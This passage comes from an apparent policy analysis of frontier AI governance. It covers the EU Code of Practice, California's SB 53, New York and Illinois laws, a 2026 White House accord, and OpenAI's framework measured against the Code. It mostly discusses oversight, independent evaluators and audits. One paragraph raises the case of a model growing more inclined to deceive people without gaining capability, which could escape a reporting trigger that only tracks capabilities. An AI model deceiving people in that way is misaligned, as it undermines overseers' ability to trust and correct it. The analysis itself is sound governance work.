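Each report has to explain why the risk is acceptable, what could invalidate that reasoning, how the company made its decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send most of the report up to 15 business days later, but its reasons for going ahead are still due by the original deadline. The Office can therefore question a launch decision soon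 after the company makes it, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to launch.

### An executive who doesn't build the models

The Code divides responsibility for risk much as the lines-of-defence model does. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive conducts risk assessments and monitors how these executives manage their risks. The board or another independent body oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from an audit function or its equivalent.

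Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that creates the risk. Meta's published arrangement would not meet this requirement if the Chief AI Officer, who runs the laboratory, is also the executive in charge of risk. Meta would come much closer to complying if it made the Director of Alignment and Risk one of its top executives, with a separate reporting line.

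But this separation isn't strictly required. The AI Office presumes that a company with this structure has met its duty to define responsibilities, but another company can argue that a different structure suits it. The Code also doesn't specify who makes the final decision to accept the risk, so a company could appoint an independent risk executive and still launch the model over their objection.

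### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Under the Code, outsiders are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. METR, which takes no payment for its reviews, probably meets the financial condition easily. It is less clear how large a fee a commercial assessor could accept before it became financially dependent.

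A company can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on tests of relevant abilities, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the company must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. This exception saves work on small updates, but the model used as the safe comparison may not have gone through the Code's full assessment. A model that went on sale before the Code was published can serve as the comparison if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risk unacceptable.

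The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a suitable search. The company must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it decides how much that uncertainty matters.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI reportedly spent one week on safety tests for GPT-4o. After a launch, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

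These evaluators test the model, but they don't have to review the company's whole argument for accepting the risk. A company could therefore satisfy the Code by having outsiders carefully test the model's biological knowledge, without getting an outside opinion on whether its safeguards would fail together.

### What the Commission can do

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

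These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can find flaws in a long technical report. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that its staff were excellent but too few. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they wanted higher pay and faster hiring because the Office competes with AI companies for the same specialists.

### California's duty to describe

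California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025).

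These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide to deploy or use a model in light of their risk assessments and safeguards, how they use third parties to assess both, and how their internal governance makes sure that staff follow these processes (DLA Piper, 2025). When they release a model, they must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part (ZwillGen). Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

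Suppose one company writes in its framework that its product team reviews residual risk and may consult outsiders, while another writes that an independent evaluator tests every model before release. Both have met the duty to describe their use of third parties. If both then launch a model that no outsider has seen, only the second has broken the law, because a developer has to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the second company to promise less. Customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and press for stronger commitments, but the law doesn't require the first company to make them.

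The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about risk, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could do it more harm by reducing trust.

California's protection for whistleblowers may help reviewers more. The law bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report and regular updates on what happens to their reports. Officers and directors also receive the reports, but the company doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. Meta's complaints protocol lacks this protection.

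This part of the law protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who asks an outside assessor for a second opinion. Employees who build models but have no safety duties may not be covered either, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking.

### New York, Illinois and rules for auditors

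New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and its regular work will include examining them.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, so a developer there won't be able to comply just by describing an internal review. But the audit needn't come before a model is launched. If it is done each December, a model released in January could be in use for 11 months before the auditor examines how the company approved it.

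California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors themselves. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to identify, but experience with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests it would work best alongside rules on who selects the auditor.

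### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. First, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, it is to empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works. Third, it is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Fourth, it is to designate an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

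The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The audit could catch a filter that someone had switched off, such as the one missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms. But a filter can work as designed and still leave too much risk, and the accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether it does.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The document also doesn't define a qualified auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break such public promises, which would give the accord some indirect legal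 force.

Progress so far has mostly been in setting deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and announced that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Meta has the most to add, because its published rules on launches don't define a role for an outside auditor or a board committee. OpenAI already has embedded assessors and a board committee that can halt a release.

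### OpenAI's compliance document against the rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the company's full framework under California's law. It is also a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for Europe, which is unpublished and may contain more.

| Point | EU code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting residual risk | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | No deployment above acceptable levels without further safeguards |
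| Measurable tiers | Required for all four specified risks | Given for three; none for harmful manipulation |
| Separate risk executive | Part of the safe harbour | None identified |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Six-monthly report | Unnecessary if abilities, tendencies and ways of using the model haven't changed | Unnecessary if abilities haven't "materially changed" |

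OpenAI's framework matches the Code on accepting risk. On independence, it probably satisfies California's law, because saying that the company "may" use outsiders describes how it uses them. But it falls short of the Code, which normally requires outside tests. OpenAI does invite outside testers in practice, but the framework doesn't promise to include them in any given launch.

The missing tiers for manipulation are a more definite gap, because the Code lets companies use other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside its list of four, and manipulation is on that list. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after launch suits it better than testing beforehand. That may be true of organised propaganda, which is easier to spot across many accounts than in a single test.

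The last row matters for misaligned models because a model could become more inclined to deceive people without becoming more capable. Under the Code, this change alone would rule out that exemption from the six-monthly report. OpenAI's wording refers only to capabilities, but a serious enough change could still trigger an update under a separate OpenAI rule for cases where the original justification no longer holds.

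OpenAI also promises to assess the framework every 12 months. Its legal department considers what the assessment should take into account, and the document doesn't require an outsider to check the result.

### Should the law make independence compulsory?

If the law required outside review, a company couldn't end it just because a finding was unwelcome. The requirement would also bind rivals, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to them while waiting for its evaluators. The Cato Institute argues that if a model caused harm, audit records would help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Cato makes this argument for voluntary audits, but compulsory audits would provide such records for every company.

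The law would have to define independence, or companies could meet the duty with a review that isn't independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from more demand for it, but the accord's wording would allow the kind of review she describes.

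Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of annual revenue for any company above California's $500 million threshold. The objection is stronger for small firms, as Desai acknowledges, and the Code allows them simpler forms of compliance.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. If the law required an independent review of every launch now, either safe models would be delayed or companies would hire auditors who knew too little to object. Unqualified auditors could be worse than none, because their reports would reassure people without good grounds. A start date in 2028, as in Illinois, gives audit firms time to train people, and they have more reason to do so once they know that developers will be required to hire auditors.

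The Code addresses companies' fears about leaked secrets by requiring evaluators to have security procedures and protect confidential information. Lawmakers could also require the most sensitive work to be done on the company's premises and computers, as Anthropic already arranges for METR. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks without giving the company control over the findings.

Cato also argues that AI companies should be free to choose their auditors without government licensing, because a licensing system could be slow and could exclude good newcomers. That is a real risk in a field whose methods change every few months. But a law could let any qualified firm join a list and require someone other than the developer to choose the auditor from it. This would keep the market open and prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
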